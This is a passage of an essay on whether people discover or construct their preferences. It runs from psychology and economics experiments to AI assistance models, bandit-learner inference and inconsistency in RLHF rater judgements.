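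This is good evidence that choosing does not always change preferences. But people who take the obviously better lottery have nothing to regret or explain, so the experiment did not create the conflict that dissonance theory relies on. Alós-Ferrer and Granic accept that they did not test choices that involve a real sacrifice.

Dissonance itself has become a less secure explanation. In another classic experiment, people who feel they have freely agreed to write an essay against their own opinion afterwards move towards the essay's position. Vaidis and colleagues recently failed to replicate this. *From the Illusion of Choice to Actual Control* reanalysed their data and found that the effect of the dissonant behaviour depended on how much choice people said they had felt. That comparison has much the same weakness as Brehm's method, because it groups people by their own answers. Those who felt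 free to refuse may have been more sympathetic to the essay's position to begin with.

### Faces that people did not choose

Another way to avoid the flaw is to mislead people about what they chose. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed students pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons. On some trials he used a conjuring trick to swap in the other one. According to *Thinking and Intelligence*, a University of Central Florida textbook, the 120 students immediately detected only 13 per cent of the swaps. Many of them gave reasons for choosing the face they had rejected. The researchers called this choice blindness.

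Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013), in *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, went on to test whether a swap affects later choices. Forty people chose from fifteen pairs of faces, and the experimenter swapped three of their choices. They later chose from all the pairs again, with no swaps. When there had been no swap the first time, they picked the same face as before 93.3 per cent of the time. After a swap, they did so only 56.6 per cent of the time. At the end, they also rated the faces they had originally rejected higher after a swap (5.2 out of 10) than without one (4.6).

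The main comparison includes the swaps that people noticed, so unlike the older experiments, it doesn't sort people by their reactions. It is therefore strong evidence that something about the swap changed what people later chose. If they had firmly preferred one face, they should have gone back to it.

The change can outlast the laboratory session. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg and colleagues (2018) secretly altered some of the answers that 140 participants gave to political questions. A week later, the participants' views had still shifted towards the altered answers, and the shift was larger among those who had argued for them. Giving reasons for a preference may therefore help to construct it.

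Recent work suggests that choice blindness is weaker than it first appeared. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, in *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025), suspected that people notice more swaps than they report. They showed 41 people pairs of colour photographs on a computer and swapped eight of each person's choices. Participants mentioned 56 per cent of the swaps at the time. When the researchers later told them about the swaps and asked which trials were affected, participants identified 84 per cent, with few false alarms. Their pupils had also widened at swaps they did not mention. Of the ten people who never objected during the experiment, nine said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of it.

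A second experiment with black-and-white faces gave a less clear result, since the 23 participants failed to report about a quarter of the swaps either at the time or afterwards. Grassi and colleagues also showed the swapped picture for five seconds and used no conjuring trick, both of which make swaps easier to notice. But whether people report a swap depends partly on the social situation. In *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* (Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues, 2025), people reported more swaps when the experimenter seemed unreliable.

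If some people in the 2013 experiment noticed a swap and politely went along with it, they may have chosen the swapped face again to be consistent with what they had told the experimenter. That would explain some of the inconsistency without any change in taste. It seems less likely to explain the later ratings, which people gave one face at a time, though it could have affected those too. Grassi and colleagues did not ask people to choose again, so their results don't show how much of the earlier effect was due to politeness.

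### Experience in markets

The economist Charles Plott thought such inconsistencies were typical of beginners. In *Rational Individual Behaviour in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996), he proposed the discovered preference hypothesis. The hypothesis is that people in an unfamiliar situation act impulsively and with little awareness of what they want, but come to act on stable, consistent preferences as they choose repeatedly, see the results and have something at stake. If he was right, an experimenter who studies people for an hour on unfamiliar tasks sees only the first stage.

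The best-known evidence for this concerns the endowment effect, people's tendency to value something more because they own it. List (2003), in *Does Market Experience Eliminate Market Anomalies?*, studied people in two real markets, one of them for sports memorabilia. He gave each person one of two items of similar value and offered to swap it for the other. Because he assigned the items at random, about half the people should have received the one they liked less and agreed to swap. About 45 per cent of professional dealers swapped, but only about 23 per cent of non-dealers did.

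Dealers might never have been prone to the endowment effect. List therefore also ran an experiment to separate the effect of experience from this kind of selection, and concluded that experience played a significant part in eliminating the endowment effect. In this case people's choices did come to depend less on what they started with, as the discovery hypothesis predicts.

But the dealers may have learned something other than their own tastes. *Reconsidering the Effect of Market Experience on the "Endowment Effect"* distinguishes uncertainty about which item a person prefers from uncertainty about trading, such as whether the other person is offering a fair deal. In its experiment, people who had to give away what they owned in a series of exchanges later traded as freely as the standard theory predicts. They seem to have become comfortable with trading, which is different from discovering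 which mug or baseball card they like.

Dealers also buy things to resell, so their choices may depend more on what an item will sell for than on how much they like it. People in a market all see roughly the same prices. If they use those prices to decide what something is worth to them, their valuations will converge for the same reason the business students' valuations diverged, because they are relying on a number somebody else supplied.

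### Preferences that the experimenters set

Economists can avoid some of these uncertainties by giving participants preferences to discover. *Preference Discovery* (Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig, 2019) reports an online experiment with imaginary goods. A formula determined how much money each good was worth to participants, but they began with only rough guesses of these values and had to learn them by trying the goods. A version of the paper appeared in *Experimental Economics* in 2020.

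Participants eventually learned most, but not all, of their preferences. They reversed some choices, mainly in the early rounds, and tried fewer new goods over time. They also became too pessimistic about the goods they had not tried. Someone who overrates a good tries it and learns the truth, but someone who underrates it doesn't try it and so keeps underrating it.

This experiment can't show that people have hidden preferences in ordinary life, because the researchers supplied the preferences. It shows what discovery would look like if people had them. Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig (2025), in *A Theory of Preference Discovery*, reach a similar conclusion mathematically. A person's choices eventually settle, but not necessarily on what she would truly prefer, because trying something new means giving up something she already knows she likes.

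When two people with different starting points end up with different preferences, that alone does not show that they constructed those preferences. Suppose that two tenants would both be happiest on a houseboat, but one had a damp canal holiday as a child and never considers a houseboat. She can rent flats contentedly for the rest of her life and make consistent choices throughout. An experimenter would have to get her to live on a houseboat to learn that she had missed something, and even then, living there might have created the new preference.

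The theory also predicts that people learn less about their preferences for goods that are rare or expensive, that they have to buy in large quantities, or that look unattractive at first. It predicts that they also learn less if they are impatient, poor, averse to risk or short of time. In these cases a stable pattern of choices is poor evidence about what would suit the person best.

### Which choices fit which hypothesis

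The experiments that found people constructing their preferences mostly had them choose between options they liked about equally. In Chen and Risen's experiments, people chose between the prints they had ranked seventh and ninth out of fifteen. Their rankings of the whole set were much steadier. Among the 40 students who ranked all the prints twice before making that choice, the average correlation between the two rankings was 0.86, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Someone whose preference between two middling prints depends on which one she happened to take home may still have firm views about the best and the worst.

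The form of the answer also matters. Most people can say that they prefer a good keyboard to a trackball, but few have any reason to know what either is worth to them to the nearest ten dollars. Naming a price, giving a score out of ten or choosing between very different things may require a comparison that people have never made, and their answers are then likely to depend on whatever the question brings to mind.

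Discovery seems more plausible when people can try something easily and often, react to it quickly, and tell what caused the reaction. Food is an example, for Balleine's rats as well as for people. People also correct some mistaken forecasts about their feelings this way. But the noise experiments suggest that quick feedback is not always enough, because people who know how unpleasant a sound is may still have no fixed idea of how much money would make up for it.

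The experiments are a poor match for choices of home, career or partner. People make these choices too rarely to learn by trial and error, and live with each one long enough for it to change them. No laboratory study has followed people through a choice like this, so applying these results to the tenant is partly guesswork. She could discover in a few nights whether traffic wakes her. But if the letting agent asked how much extra rent she would pay for a bedroom at the back, she would probably have to make up an answer on the spot, and it might depend on which flat he had shown her first.

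## Inferring the goals of someone who is still learning them

A film service learns what a new subscriber likes mainly from what she watches. If she tries horror, musicals and documentaries before finding that she enjoys thrillers most, her viewing record will be full of choices she wouldn't repeat. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) uses a case like this to show why it is hard to infer what someone wants while she is still finding out. Most preference-learning methods treat the early films as slips by someone who already knew she preferred thrillers. Random slips tend to cancel out as the record gets longer, but a learner's mistakes may not, because one bad experience can affect all her later choices.

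### Choices as evidence of settled preferences

Engineers usually model slips with the Boltzmann rule, P(a) ∝ exp(βR(a)), where R(a) is the reward a person gets from option a and β is her reliability. Suppose one flat is worth 0.7 a month to her, another is worth 0.5, and β is 5. The odds of her picking the better one are exp(5 × 0.2), or about 2.7 to 1, so she picks it in about 73 months out of 100. An observer can run the calculation backwards. If she spent 73 months in one flat and 27 in the other, his best estimate of the difference in their monthly value to her is ln(73/27) ÷ 5, or about 0.2.

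He needs to know β to do this, because the same record would also fit a difference of 0.1 and a β of 10. He also has to assume that her chance of choosing each flat was the same every month, so he learns nothing from the order of her choices. If a film service made this assumption, it would treat ten horror films in January and none afterwards the same as ten spread over the year, even though the first viewer seems to have tried horror and gone off it.

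### Assistants whose users know what they want

People can also teach a machine what they want. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, pointed out that making a cup of coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach a robot to make coffee. The robot would learn more if the person showed it where she keeps the spare supplies. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour, does not account for such teaching because it assumes that the person acts as if the robot were not there.

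They therefore described the problem as a game in which a human and a robot act in the same environment and receive the same reward. The reward depends on a parameter θ, which stays fixed throughout. The human observes θ at the start and the robot doesn't, but both know the prior probability of each possible value. Because the reward is shared, the robot gains by learning θ and the human gains by teaching it to the robot.

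In one of their examples, a person needs office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple is worth 1 − θ. She makes two items while the robot watches, and the robot then makes either 50 of each or 90 of one kind. Suppose θ is 0.49. If she thought only about her own two items, she would make two staples, worth 1.02, instead of one of each, worth 1. But if the robot began with no idea of θ, it would conclude only that θ was below a half, and would make 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each, she gives up 0.02, but the robot infers that she likes them about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50, which is 4.1 more than the 90 staples.

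She can choose the right lesson only because she knows that θ is 0.49. Someone who had never used a stapler couldn't tell which demonstration would mislead the robot. Researchers still commonly assume that the human knows the objective. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), she knows it from the start and the robot has to infer it. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026), the preference can change from round to round, but the human always sees the new one before she acts.

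### Two flats and a bad month

Much earlier, economists had considered people who are unsure of their own preferences. Herbert Simon remarked in 1955 that an organism doesn't know how well it likes cheese until it has eaten some. In 1975 the economist Richard Cyert and the statistician Morris DeGroot proposed a theory of adaptive utility, in which a person estimates how much utility an outcome will bring, compares the estimate with what she gets, and revises it by Bayes' rule. *Some Examples of Adaptive Utility* (Cyert and DeGroot 1987) describes early exploration as an investment in information. *Sequential Decision Making with Adaptive Utility* (Houlding 2008) reports that the theory had received little attention since its introduction.

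A small example shows how badly an observer can go wrong by overlooking this kind of learning. A lodger can rent either of two flats by the month. She knows one well, and it is worth 0.5 a month to her. She has never tried the other, where a month would be worth 1 to her with probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise. Its expected value is therefore 0.7 a month, which makes it the better flat for her.

The lodger doesn't know that the probability is 0.7. Before she moves in, she considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. After g good months and b bad ones, her estimate of what the new flat is worth is

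(g + 1) ÷ (g + b + 2)

Each month she takes the flat with the higher estimate, and if they tie she takes the new one.

Her first estimate is ½, which is a tie, so she moves into the new flat. If her bad months there ever outnumber her good ones, her estimate falls below ½ and she goes back to the old flat. While she lives there she learns nothing more about the new one, so her estimate doesn't change and she never returns to it.

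Let x be the probability that she ever gives up the new flat. A bad first month, which has probability 0.3, ends the trial immediately. After a good first month, the bad months have to catch up and then overtake, and each of those steps has probability x. Therefore

x = 0.3 + 0.7x²

The solutions are 1 and 3/7. The smaller one is correct here, because good months are more common than bad ones. So she has a 43 per cent chance of abandoning the better flat for good. In seven out of ten such cases, she leaves after a single bad month.

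Suppose her first month in the new flat is bad, and an observer sees her spend the next eleven months in the old one. If he assumes settled preferences and a β of 5, he will estimate that the old flat is better by ln(11) ÷ 5, or about 0.48 a month, and that the new one is worth almost nothing to her. After three years she has spent 35 months in the old flat and one in the new, and his estimate of the difference has grown to 0.71. He has become more confident of the wrong answer, although she has learned nothing about the new flat since the first month.

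An observer who knew how she learns, and who also began with a uniform prior, would now value the new flat at 1/3, as she does, and would still give it a one in four chance of being better than the old one. Her later months in the old flat would not change these estimates, because she would have stayed there however good the new flat was. He could therefore see that another trial might be worth suggesting, while the observer who took her preferences to be settled would have no reason to suggest one.

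The lodger's rule is short-sighted. If she treated her early months as an investment, as Cyert and DeGroot recommended, she would give the new flat more time. That would make the mistake less likely, but she could still leave after a long enough run of bad months.

### Helping someone who is still learning

Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019), in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, studied how a robot could help someone in the lodger's position. In a bandit problem, named after slot machines, a person repeatedly chooses among options whose average rewards she doesn't know. She has to divide her time between trying options and using the one that has done best so far. In the assistive version, each round has three steps.

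1. The human asks for an option, based on the options she has had before and the rewards they gave her.
2. The robot sees her request but has never seen her rewards. It chooses an option, which may not be the one she asked for.
3. The human sees which option the robot chose and receives the reward from it.

The researchers measured success by regret, which is the total reward lost by not having the best option every time. They first considered a human who knows what she wants but sometimes makes mistakes. She asks for each option with a fixed probability, and for the best one most often. The robot can give her whichever option she has asked for most. It may be wrong early on, but its expected total regret stays finite however long it works for her. If the lodger had settled preferences and a β of 5, that total would be below 1.8 by the researchers' formula, the equivalent of about nine months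 in the worse flat.

When the human is still learning, no robot can guarantee this. For any strategy in an ordinary bandit problem, there are cases in which regret grows at least logarithmically with time, because the learner must occasionally check that a neglected option isn't better. The robot can't do better, since it has less information than somebody who sees the rewards. Regret that grows logarithmically only doubles between round 100 and round 10,000, but it has no upper limit.

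Copying the most frequent request also stops working. Suppose a robot chooses flats for the lodger this way, breaking ties by her latest request. If her first month in the new flat is bad, she asks for the old one. Each flat now has one request, so the robot puts her in the old flat. She learns nothing there and asks for it again, and from then on neither has any reason to change. This happens at least 30 per cent of the time. Chan and colleagues proved that, in a similar case, such a pair can keep losing a fixed average amount per round for ever.

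They also found a remedy that works in the long run for anyone who most often asks for the option with the best record so far. The robot occasionally puts the lodger in each flat regardless of what she asks for, and does so less and less often. The rest of the time, it gives her the flat she has requested most often. She would eventually have enough good months in the new flat to start asking for it, but she would also have to spend some months in flats she had not asked for.

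A poor learner can be easier to help than a good one. Suppose every reward is either 1 or 0, and a person always asks for the same option again after a 1 and a different one after a 0. On her own she does badly, because she leaves even the best option after every 0. But a robot can infer her last reward from each request, so it can keep a complete record of her rewards and use the best available bandit strategy on her behalf. Together they do as well as an ideal learner would alone. Someone who averages her experience more sensibly might ask for the same option after either reward, and the robot could not tell which she had received.

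Chan and colleagues tested these ideas with simulated people who chose among four options 50 times. They trained a neural network to assist each kind of learner, and another to assist someone who already knew the best option but sometimes chose a different one by mistake. The table shows the change in total reward compared with no help.

| How the simulated person chose | Robot trained for that learner | Robot trained for someone who knew the best option |
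|---|---|---|
| Best record so far, with occasional random choices | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Same option after a 1, different option after a 0 | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Each option as often as it seemed likely to be the best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Optimistic about unfamiliar options, with some randomness | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Nearly optimal learning | −0.71 | −1.50 |

In four of the five cases, the robot that assumed settled preferences was worse than no help. The exception was the optimistic learner, which is somewhat reassuring because other researchers had used its rule to model how people behave in bandit problems. Even with a robot trained for it, the nearly optimal learner did slightly worse than with no help. Chan and colleagues attributed this to imperfect training, since a robot that simply obeyed would have caused no loss.

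In another version, the robot could choose an option itself or let the human choose. When researchers trained it to help a learner, it first picked options to give her experience, then watched what she chose, and finally acted on what it had seen. A robot trained for someone with settled preferences skipped the first stage.

A robot that knows a person is learning may still fail to help her if she learns differently than it expects. The robot trained for the nearly optimal learner reduced the rewards of almost every other kind of learner. Koller, Patten and Vincze (2021), in *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings*, gave a robot an accurate model of a simulated person who was too averse to risk, but the improvement still fell just short of statistical significance. Neither study involved real people, so their results cannot show how much an assistant would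 help or harm the tenant.

### What an observer can learn from a competent learner

Abdel Sadek and colleagues asked what someone could infer by watching a learner without helping her. Their first kind of learner is called no-regret. If R\* is the true reward function and aₜ is her choice in round t, her regret after T rounds is

maxₐ Σ R\*(a) − Σ R\*(aₜ)

where each sum runs over all T rounds. She is a no-regret learner if this total grows more slowly than T, so that her average loss per round shrinks towards zero. For example, she might have lost 10 in total after 100 rounds and 100 after 10,000. Her average loss would have fallen from 0.1 to 0.01.

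An observer can easily learn such a person's best option by always guessing that it is the one she chose last. His guesses repeat her choices one round late, so if rewards lie between 0 and 1, his total loss from acting on these guesses is at most 1 more than hers, and his average loss also shrinks towards zero.

The observer can't in general learn how much the learner likes the other options. Suppose she rents flat A every month from the start. She has no regret if A is worth 1 to her and B is worth 0, or if both are worth ½. Her behaviour is the same in both cases however long the observer watches, so any estimate he makes must be far from the truth in at least one of them.

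The observer would need this information if the tenant's favourite were unavailable. If somebody else has rented the flat on the busy street, the letting agent needs to know whether she would prefer the silent house or the bedroom above the nightclub. He could not learn this from months of watching her live happily in the flat.

The encouraging result about the best option also assumes a no-regret learner. The lodger isn't one, because there is a 3/7 chance that she will lose 0.2 a month for ever, an expected loss of about 0.09 a month. An observer who copies her last choice will be stuck with the wrong flat whenever she is. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also assume that an option gives the same reward every time, in which case the lodger would have learned what the new flat was worth after a single month. They leave open whether their results hold when rewards vary by chance.

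### Learners who keep making slips

The observer can learn more if the person keeps making slips. The researchers' second kind of learner chooses by the Boltzmann rule, but uses her current estimates of the rewards instead of the true ones. They assume that these estimates approach the truth quickly enough for her total error to grow more slowly than the number of rounds. However well she knows the options, she still has some chance of choosing each one.

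The observer counts how often she has chosen each option and works backwards, as he did when he inferred a difference of 0.2 from 73 months in one flat and 27 in the other. Her early choices distort the count, but they make up a shrinking share of it. If her total error grows in proportion to √T, with high probability his grows only slightly faster, so his average error also shrinks towards zero. The method works for every option, including her second and third choices.

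The observer must know β, and he can recover only the differences between rewards, since adding the same amount to every reward would not change her choices. The guarantee holds only after she has tried every option at least once, and it is weak for options she rarely chooses. If there are hundreds of flats, the observer may have to wait a very long time.

The learner in this result also behaves strangely, because she comes to know exactly what each flat is worth to her and yet keeps renting the worse ones at a steady rate. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that the Boltzmann rule is not itself a model of learning or exploration. They also say that it doesn't capture the limits of human judgement, because following it perfectly would require estimating every reward perfectly.

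The researchers conjecture that an observer could predict a Boltzmann learner's eventual choice probabilities with a total error of at most about β√(|A|T), where |A| is the number of options. They measure the error by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way of comparing probabilities. They make a similar conjecture for cases in which a choice affects what happens next, as when taking a job in one city affects which homes are practical. They proved that no such guarantee is possible for no-regret learners.

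If the conjectures are true, an observer could also identify a Boltzmann learner's best option. The paper lists this as an open question too, although a rough version seems to follow from the counting method. If all the observer's estimates are within 0.05 of the truth, the option with the highest estimate is at most 0.1 worse than the best one.

### When the observer knows how she learns

The impossibility result for no-regret learners applies when the observer knows only that the learner does well in the long run. If he also knows the rule she follows, he can learn about the options' rewards from how long she spends on worse ones. Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) observed in *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator* that how soon someone gives up an option can indicate how bad it was. If she leaves one flat after two months and another after fifty, the first was probably much worse. For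 two well-known families of learning rule, they showed how to estimate the average reward of every option from the learner's choices alone.

But an efficient learner gives an observer little evidence about bad options, because she tries each one only about log T times in T rounds. Guo and colleagues proved that if she tries an option n times on average, the observer's expected error in estimating its value cannot in general be smaller than 1/(16√n). Extending the record from 100 rounds to 10,000 would double the number of times she tries a bad option, but would reduce this lower bound by only about 30 per cent.

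Under some learning rules, an observer can work out only which option the learner likes best. Suppose a lodger decides in advance to spend three months in each of four flats and then keep the one she liked best. Her choices during the first year are the same whatever she experiences, so an observer learns nothing about how the other three flats compare with one another. Guo and colleagues use a similar rule to show that long-run success does not guarantee informative choices.

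Even an observer who knows the rule may recover only what the learner believes. The lodger who left after one bad month values the new flat at 1/3, but it is worth 0.7 to her. In *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026) therefore try to infer a learner's beliefs instead of the true rewards. They study learners who choose at random, favouring the options that currently seem most likely to be best. An observer can calculate how much better such a learner thinks one option is than another if he knows her exact probability of choosing each option as it changes over time, how uncertain she was at the start, and how much rewards vary.

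In practice the observer has to estimate the probabilities from her choices, and this gets harder as she makes up her mind. Someone who thinks flat A is much better than flat B will rent it nearly every month, and so will someone who thinks it is only a little better but is sure of it. Petriconi and colleagues restrict their estimates to rounds in which both the option she picks and her eventual favourite still have a reasonable chance of being chosen. He can therefore learn most about her opinion of the alternatives while she is still exploring them, when that opinion is most likely to change.

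Companies that recommend things have the same difficulty. *Learning the Optimal Recommendation from Explorative Users* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2021) models a user who rejects items that seem clearly worse than others and learns from the ones she accepts. The system can observe only whether she accepts an item, not how much she enjoys it. It can still find the best item for her, but cutting its chance of error from 10 per cent to 1 per cent takes about ten times as many recommendations. Yao and colleagues proved that no method can improve on this rate, and they attribute the extra recommendations to the limited feedback.

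### A true reward that exists in advance

Chan and colleagues, Abdel Sadek and colleagues, and the researchers who study learning from bandit learners all assume a true reward function that exists before the person's first choice and stays fixed. In the lodger's case, the new flat was already worth 0.7 a month to her before she made any choice. Her goal was hidden, and she and the observer were both trying to discover it from different evidence.

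These models don't cover indeterminate goals. If nothing yet settles whether a back bedroom on a busy street would count as quiet, there is no true reward for that flat. The tenant's regret, meaning how much she loses by living somewhere else, is then undefined, and an observer cannot estimate it more accurately by collecting more data.

Giving the observer a probability distribution over possible reward functions doesn't solve this. If he thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the flat would satisfy the tenant, he is assuming that the question already has an answer and that her choices will help him find it. But if she hasn't settled the question, her next choice may be part of how she settles it.

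Defining the true reward as whatever the person prefers in the end would not fix the models, because that preference may depend on what she tried first. Suppose the tenant would grow to love any home she lived in for a year. If she started in the country, she would end up preferring the country, and any months in town would count as mistakes. The reverse would hold if she started in town. Either way, she would look like a competent learner closing in on a fixed favourite. An observer who copied her last choice would be right about what she now preferred, but wrong to conclude that she had preferred it before she moved in.

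Ananthakrishnan and colleagues allow preferences to change, but require the whole sequence to be fixed before the interaction begins. They show why with a game in which the human has one of three preferences but only two signals for communicating it, and the assistant scores a point for guessing it correctly. For any fixed sequence, some pair of strategies would have scored at least two thirds of a point per round. But if an opponent can choose each new preference after seeing how the human and assistant have been playing, it can hold them to an average of half a point. The gap stays at one sixth of a point per round or more, however long they play.

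This worst case shows only that the guarantee for preferences fixed in advance does not hold for someone whose preferences respond to what the assistant does. It does not show how badly an assistant would serve an ordinary person of this kind, because people's tastes do not change in order to defeat their assistants. The tenant would be such a person if an assistant had chosen the flat on the busy street for her and she had grown fond of the street by living there.

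## Language models and users who have not settled what they want

Unsettled goals affect language models both in development and in use. Developers train and test models on people's judgements of their outputs, and some of those people have no settled standard to apply. People also ask the finished models for an essay or a holiday plan before they know what kind they want.

### Ratings with no preference behind them

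RLHF treats each human judgement as a noisy reading of a standard the person already has. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that some judgements do not come from any preference. Political scientists have known about this problem since at least 1964, when Philip Converse reported that people's answers to the same political questions, asked months apart, were often only weakly related. Many people apparently had no opinion and answered to be cooperative.

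Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish four types of response. The table gives an example of each from PRISM, a dataset in which people rated language models' replies. In every row, one person rated the same reply more than once and gave it different scores out of 100.

| Type of response | What the person rated | Scores | What the researchers advise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: the person has no preference | A friendly reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
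| Constructed preference: the person puts one together from whatever stands out | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 | Ask in a better way and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artefact: the task has gone wrong | A reply that only repeats the prompt | 47, 1 | Fix the task or screen the raters |
| Genuine preference, which may not be firm yet | A reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person | 63, 85 | Use it for training |

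Measurement artefacts can also arise when people understand the question differently. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, and another comforting. Each rater could still give the same score every time, so repeating the question would not reveal the problem.

To find inconsistent ratings in PRISM, the researchers looked for pairs of very similar prompts where the same person's scores differed by at least 15 points. They found 136 such pairs among 683 candidates. Only 65 of these had the same prompt and the same reply, and only 44 of those also had both replies from the same model. So about half of the 136 pairs compare scores for replies that differed at least slightly.

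The researchers sorted the 44 strictest cases by hand and counted 25 non-attitudes, 14 constructed preferences, 4 artefacts and 1 genuine but unsettled preference. They decided largely by asking whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about that sort of content. They classed all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and the like as non-attitudes, and none of the 18 involving opinions, values or creative tasks. They take this pattern as support for their categories, but the support is weak because they had sorted the cases partly by content. And since they started from inconsistent ratings, the counts do not measure how common non-attitudes are among ratings in general.

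In the other dataset, PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various requests to a model are, on a scale from 0 to 100. Nobody rated the same request twice, so the researchers compared ratings within seven pairs of similar requests, three of which they judged equivalent in meaning. In 16.7 per cent of the 281 comparisons within those three pairs, a person's scores differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing.

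Some of that variation may be reasonable. In one of the "equivalent" pairs, both requests were for ways to find weaknesses in an app, but only one included an assurance that nobody would exploit them. For a different pair, the researchers expected a similar assurance to lower the harm score. The remaining four pairs avoid this problem because one request in each was supposed to be worse. In 7.9 per cent of those 392 comparisons, people rated the supposedly milder request more than 15 points higher for harm, which is harder to explain as sensitivity to a detail.

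### What happens when inconsistent raters are left out

Ghafouri and colleagues then asked what would change if developers ignored the least consistent raters. For each person and each theme, such as privacy or self-harm, they calculated

inconsistency = variance of her ratings on that theme ÷ variance expected if the same number of requests came at random from all her ratings

A value near 1 means her ratings on the theme vary as much as a random selection of her ratings would. Most people's averages were below 1, so their ratings had some structure.

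The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13.19 points higher on average than the less consistent half. If both halves supplied the same number of ratings, removing the less consistent half would raise the overall mean by half that gap, or about 6.6 points. The paper's summary incorrectly gives the full 13.19 points as the shift in the mean from filtering.

The researchers also simulated a common situation in which only five people rate each request and the majority decides whether it counts as harmful. They report that filtering out inconsistent raters reverses the majority label for 18.6 per cent of requests. An appendix lists 17 reversals when only the more consistent half of raters take part and 11 when only the less consistent half do, but does not explain how these counts relate to the percentage. It has no figure for leaving out half the raters at random, which would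 help show how many reversals come from inconsistency in particular.

A larger difficulty is that the measure uses one person's ratings of different requests on the same theme, not repeated ratings of the same request. Suppose one rater gives five requests about privacy 95, 100, 90, 100 and 95, while another gives them 20, 80, 40, 90 and 60. The variances are 14 and 656. The second rater might give the same five scores a month later, because she thinks some of the requests are harmless and others are not. Dividing by her usual variance allows for how widely she spreads her scores in general, but not for how much these particular requests differ.

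The main result, a 13-point gap, may also be partly an artifact of the measure. If someone rates nearly everything on a theme close to 100, her ratings can't vary much, so she will tend to look both strict and consistent. The gap therefore does not establish that people with firmer opinions about harm are stricter.

### Whether the preference is absent or still forming

Someone who really does rate the same thing differently may do so because she is still making up her mind. Ghafouri and colleagues note that a genuine but unsettled preference "may crystallize with deliberation", and they would keep it for training. But they identified their one example partly by its moderate scores and the moderate gap of 22 points between them. The person who rated the Kanye West reply gave it scores 33 points apart, and might equally have been working out whether a chatbot should be neutral about such things.

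Two ratings are not enough to tell these cases apart. Suppose two people each rate a reply 40 and later 70. The researcher gives them time to think and asks twice more. One answers 72 and 71, and the other answers 25 and 90. The first person was probably forming a view, while the second still seems not to have one. The first may not have had a hidden view from the start, since being asked repeatedly may have helped her form it. She may also just have remembered her last answer.

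If a developer removes the first person after her second rating, the dataset loses the 71 as well as the 40. It keeps people who had made up their minds beforehand, including any who had never considered another view. Perhaps they understand the subject better. But a person who gives 100 to every request is also perfectly consistent, so consistency alone can't show better understanding, as Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge.

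Their results also suggest that removing inconsistent raters discards more data than necessary. Inconsistency varied more between themes than between raters, and a rater's age, politics, education and other recorded traits hardly predicted it. If people are unsure about one subject, a developer could keep their ratings on others and record that opinion on this one is unsettled.

The easiest check that Ghafouri and colleagues recommend is to repeat 5 to 8 per cent of the items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat. They also suggest letting people answer "unsure". That option would catch some non-attitudes before they were recorded as ratings, though someone still forming a view might also choose it. They leave open whether filtering or reweighting the ratings would produce a better reward model.

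### Standards that change during grading

Developers who test language models often want to check thousands of outputs, so they write automatic checks, either in code or as instructions to another model. These checks have to reflect what the developer counts as a good output. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) presents EvalGen, a tool that helps developers create such checks. The developer writes criteria or accepts suggestions from a language model, and EvalGen generates several possible checks for each criterion. Meanwhile, the developer marks a sample of outputs as good or bad, and EvalGen keeps the checks that agree best with those marks.

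Shankar and colleagues had nine people who built products with language models try a tool for evaluating model outputs, in sessions of about an hour. Most worked on a prompt for extracting named entities, such as people and companies, from 100 tweets. They needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they learned what their criteria were by grading. Even the two who graded some outputs before choosing any criteria later refined those criteria. The researchers called this "criteria drift", a change in a person's standards for judging outputs that is caused by judging them.

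Five participants' criteria drifted in two ways. The participants added criteria when they saw a new sort of bad output, and they reinterpreted criteria they already had. For example, two participants began by requiring every entity to be a proper noun. After seeing many outputs fail, they wanted to require only that most entities be proper nouns.

With many of the added criteria, people seem to be learning what they want. Suppose an output lists the same company three times. A developer who had never thought of that fault would probably have objected to it if someone had described it to her beforehand, much as Nora would have refused the arsenic in her tea.

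The criterion about hashtags looks more like specification. All the participants wanted to keep hashtags out of the results, but the words "no hashtags" did not settle what the tool should do with a tweet containing "#Nike". One participant wanted the tool to list "Nike" without the symbol, and another did not want it listed at all. EvalGen gave both the same check, which looked for the hashtag symbol and suited only the first. A third participant began to wonder which treatment was right only after seeing outputs of both kinds.

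The change from "all" to "most" proper nouns is more suspicious. Shankar and colleagues describe participants as reinterpreting criteria to fit the model's behaviour. These two participants may have realised that an occasional common noun does no harm, or they may have got used to what the model could do, like the tenant who lowers her minimum score after weeks of disappointing viewings. As with the tenant, one could check by offering them an output with only proper nouns and no added drawbacks, and seeing whether they prefer it.

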